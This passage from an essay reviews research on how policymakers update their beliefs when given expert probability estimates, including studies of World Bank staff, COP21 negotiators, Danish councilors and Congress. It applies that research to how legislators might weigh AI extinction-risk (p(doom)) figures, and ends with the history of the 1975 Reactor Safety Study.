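Suppose a senator puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 4%, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, so her variance, V, is 4. An expert tells her 16%. If the expert's standard deviation is also 2 points, the expert's variance, W, is 4. Then k, the share of the gap she should close, is 0.5, and she should move to 10%. If the expert's standard deviation is 6 points, W is 36, k is 0.1, and she should move to 5.2%. A senator who ignored variance completely would move equally far in both cases. The model assumes bell-shaped uncertainty, which fits small probabilities poorly, but less certain estimates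 should still get less weight without that assumption. A senator who hears only "16%" has to guess W, so a single-number estimate can lead even a careful listener to neglect variance.

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, looked for this mistake among 400 people connected with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, mostly mid-level government officials, and the rest were researchers and staff of aid organizations. Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a program, such as payments to families who send their children to school. They then saw hypothetical results from two studies and assigned probabilities again. Vivalt and Coville randomly varied how precise the results were and whether they were better or worse than the participant expected.

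In one analysis, participants gave imprecise results too much weight compared with precise ones, by about 0.12 on the 0-to-1 scale of k. Two other analyses found no significant effect, so the evidence that officials neglect variance is suggestive but not strong. Participants still took some account of precision. When they divided real money between programs, those who had seen imprecise results gave 8.4 percentage points less to the cash program and gave more to further research.

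The evidence for optimism was somewhat stronger. Participants moved further toward results that were better than they expected than toward worse ones. Vivalt and Coville simulated the combined effect of both biases on someone who reads six typical studies of a program. That person would expect enrollment to rise by 4.5 percentage points, compared with 4.1 for an ideal reasoner, and their range of plausible effects would be 31% too narrow.

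For p(doom), the two biases would sometimes work against each other. An official who hears a frightening guess might give it too much weight because he ignores its uncertainty, and too little because it is bad news. Both biases would push him toward believing a reassuring guess, so LeCun's estimate of less than 0.01% could have an advantage over Hinton's even if both were equally uncertain. But this depends on what the official regards as good news. Participants probably wanted the aid programs to work, whereas a legislator who already campaigns against AI companies might welcome a high p(doom).

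Policymakers were also more confident in their initial beliefs than researchers were, although they knew less about the programs. Confidence is therefore weak evidence that a member of Congress has studied the subject.

Vivalt and Coville found that people took more account of a study's precision when they saw the number of people in it than when they saw an equivalent range. They also list decision aids for policy staff, studied by Mattie Toma and Elizabeth Bell, among several approaches that have had some success.

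With AI surveys, however, the number of participants could be misleading. Katja Grace's question about the next 100 years drew answers from 655 researchers, enough to estimate fairly well what researchers like them think on average. Asking 65,000 would make that estimate more precise, but we would know no more about whether the researchers are right.

### Climate forecasts at the Paris conference

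Of these experiments, the one most like a senator hearing an expert's p(doom) took place at the 2015 UN climate conference in Paris, where Bosetti, Weber and colleagues recruited 217 policymakers for *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*. More than half were negotiators, including eight heads of delegations.

The policymakers first gave probabilities for four ranges of global warming by 2100. Only 18% gave probabilities that added up to 100%, so the researchers had to rescale the rest. The policymakers' work involved climate forecasts, so the mistake suggests that even experienced officials need help with probabilities.

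The policymakers then saw what climate models predicted for a particular path of emissions, and gave probabilities for that path. About 19% adopted the models' forecast almost exactly, and 61% moved toward it. Another 18% didn't change any of their four answers. On average, the new answers stayed closer to the policymakers' earlier answers than to the models' forecast. A comparison group of 140 business students started with similar beliefs but moved further toward the forecast.

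The policymakers were more confident in their first answers than the students were, which may partly explain why they changed their answers less. Negotiators changed their answers less than other policymakers did, perhaps because they didn't want to contradict their country's official position. Some participants may also have misunderstood the task and allowed for emissions following a different path.

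The researchers thought the rational response for anyone without special knowledge was to adopt the models' forecast. That isn't true of p(doom), because no tested model produces it, so a senator who hardly changes their view after hearing 20% may be reasoning well. But the negotiators' reluctance is probably still relevant, because a member of Congress who has already promised to help American companies beat China has a position to protect, as the negotiators did.

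The format of the forecast also mattered. Some policymakers saw only the average and the range that covered 90% of the models' predictions. Others also saw a dot for every model, and their answers were closer to the forecast for three of the four temperature ranges. The dots made no significant difference to the students' answers, so a format that works with the public may work differently with officials. A committee could similarly plot every AI researcher's answer instead of quoting the median. Members would then see that many answers were close to zero and a few were above 70%.

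The Paris policymakers kept their beliefs, while many participants in the World Bank experiment readily changed theirs. Familiarity may explain some of the difference. Vivalt and Coville found that people who knew more about a type of program generally changed their minds less. A p(doom) estimate may therefore influence members most when they have never thought about the subject, and much less once they have taken a side.

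### Evidence that contradicts a politician's views

Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, tested how well politicians read evidence they dislike. They surveyed 954 Danish city councilors, 39% of the country's total. One experiment compared parent satisfaction at two schools. At the first, 107 parents were satisfied and 32 were dissatisfied. At the second, 47 were satisfied and 9 were dissatisfied. The second school did better, with 84% satisfied compared with 77%, but a reader who looks only at the number of satisfied parents will choose the first.

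About three quarters of the councilors chose correctly when the schools were called A and B. Other councilors saw one school labeled public and the other private, a distinction that divides Danish politicians. The researchers ran a similar experiment on road maintenance. Between 84% and 98% of the councilors whose views the results supported read the labeled tables correctly, compared with 38% to 61% of those whose views the results contradicted most strongly. Ordinary Danes showed a broadly similar bias.

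In another experiment, more evidence did not reduce the bias, although the researchers had expected it to. Councilors compared providers of rehabilitation after injuries, using one, three or five lines of figures that all favored the same provider. When the private provider was better, councilors' attitudes influenced their answers more with five lines than with one. Adding lines made no significant difference when the public provider was better.

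This test lasted only a few minutes, and politicians may respond differently to years of evidence. In *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs*, Dahlmann and Petersen write that growing evidence on global warming has persuaded millions of people. They expect evidence to change politicians' attitudes eventually too.

An advocate for AI safety might therefore gain little by giving a skeptical member five surveys instead of one. Unlike the Danish tables, p(doom) has no correct answer that anyone can calculate, which leaves more room for attitudes to affect how members interpret it. But Danes have long argued over public and private services, and the parties in Congress haven't yet divided so clearly over AI extinction. Members of both called for urgent action in September 2026. If the parties take opposite sides, members will probably find it harder to agree on what a survey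 found.

### Politicians who have to explain themselves

Legislators often have to justify their opinions in public hearings. Earlier studies had found that ordinary people reason more carefully when they have to explain a judgment. Christensen and Moynihan (2020), in *Motivated reasoning and policy information*, tested whether the same is true of politicians. They asked 889 Danish councilors and 2,109 members of the public to compare providers of care for the elderly, and told some of them they would have to justify their evaluations.

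When they had to justify themselves, members of the public relied less on their prior attitudes, but the politicians relied on them more. A separate experiment, which included 718 councilors, found that having to do so made both groups put more effort into examining the information. The politicians evidently used that effort to defend what they already believed. Christensen and Moynihan suggest that politicians have stronger reasons to be consistent, because voters and other observers punish them if they seem to change their views.

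The councilors' answers appear to come from the same 2014 survey that Baekgaard and colleagues used, so the two studies shouldn't count as independent evidence that politicians are biased. The finding about justification is new, though.

If American legislators react the same way, a senator might consider a 10% estimate more fairly in a closed briefing than in front of cameras, which would be an argument for meetings like Schumer's forum. But a closed briefing shields the expert from outside criticism, since nobody outside can point out that he gave no time horizon or that his figure covers more than extinction. A committee could get some of the benefits of both privacy and outside scrutiny by letting members ask questions in private and then publishing the experts' written answers.

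Politicians can also avoid unwelcome evidence without misreading it. Christensen and Moynihan describe an earlier Danish study in which left-leaning politicians generally considered academic results less important than students' well-being. When they learned that public schools did better academically, they ranked academic results higher. Similarly, a member of Congress can accept an estimate of a 10% risk of extinction and decide that losing to China would be worse. That judgment may be sincere, so an observer can't call it bias without knowing what the member would have said about a lower estimate.

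Some kinds of accountability seem to help. In an American experiment that the same article cites, researchers sent state legislators letters warning that false statements could damage their reputations and lose them votes. Those legislators were less likely to receive a bad rating from fact-checkers afterward. Similar letters might discourage mistakes such as Lord Fairfax's misreporting of Amodei's estimate in the House of Lords. Fact-checkers would have to compare each quotation with the original interview, which would not show whether the estimate itself was right.

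### Who informs Congress

Legislators choose most of the experts they listen to. For *How Are Politicians Informed?* (2023), Pamela Ban, Ju Yeon Park and Hye Young You collected records of 74,082 congressional hearings from 1960 to 2018, with more than 750,000 witnesses. They found that some kinds of witnesses provide more analysis than others, and that partisan considerations affect whom committees invite.

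The choice of witnesses matters even more for p(doom) than for most subjects, because experts' estimates range from nearly zero to nearly 100%. A chairman can get almost any average by choosing whom to invite, even if no witness exaggerates. Ban and her colleagues studied what witnesses offer to Congress, but not whether they change votes.

In *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved* (2021), Max Crowley and colleagues describe a randomized trial of a program that put congressional offices in touch with researchers on children and families. Offices in the program came to value research for understanding issues more than other offices did, and their members used research more in the bills they introduced.

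This is better evidence than most because real offices took part and the researchers examined actual bills. It suggests that a continuing relationship with staff can affect what legislators write, though a percentage given in a five-minute exchange may not. But child policy researchers can cite many studies of programs governments have already tried, while someone advising an office on extinction risk from AI would have to rely much more on forecasts and laboratory tests. A bill can also mention research without using it well, as with the finding that quotes Hinton.

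In *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (2025), Alexander Furnas and colleagues compared the scientific papers cited by congressional committees and think tanks. Committees under Democratic control cited science more often than those under Republican control, and the two sides seldom cited the same papers. If citations on AI follow this pattern, a survey that becomes a standard reference for one party might rarely appear in the other's documents. Citations are an imperfect measure of influence, though. A committee may cite a paper to support a decision it has already made, and a member may learn a p(doom) from the news without ever citing a source.

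### The Reactor Safety Study

In the 1970s, Congress argued at length over an official estimate of catastrophic risk. The U.S. government had commissioned the Reactor Safety Study to estimate the likelihood of serious accidents at nuclear power plants. Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the study, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the final version in October 1975.

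The full study ran to thousands of pages, but most people encountered its short executive summary. The summary compared a hundred reactors with more familiar dangers and put their chance of killing 1,000 or more people at about one in a million a year, roughly the same as for meteor strikes. Supporters of nuclear power found the comparison very useful. However, it counted only deaths soon after an accident, not deaths from cancer years later. The summary also gave little idea of how uncertain the probabilities were.

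Representative Morris Udall, an Arizona Democrat, held a hearing on the study in 1976 and pressed the commission to have it reviewed. In 1977 the commission appointed a group of outside experts led by the physicist Harold Lewis. They reported the next year that they couldn't tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but that it had greatly understated the uncertainty. They praised the study's basic method and recommended using it more widely, but said the summary described the study poorly.

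In January 1979 the commission withdrew any endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall risk reliable. About ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident caused no immediate deaths, so it didn't refute the comparison with meteors, but it made reassuring summaries much harder to believe. Regulators later used the study's method more, mainly to find weak points in particular plants.

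Correcting a summary of Rasmussen's study took more than three years, even though the published study included its assumptions and calculations. Udall's reviewers could examine the failure rates Rasmussen had used and show where he had been too confident. A committee reviewing Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20% would have no calculations to examine and would first have to ask him what he meant.
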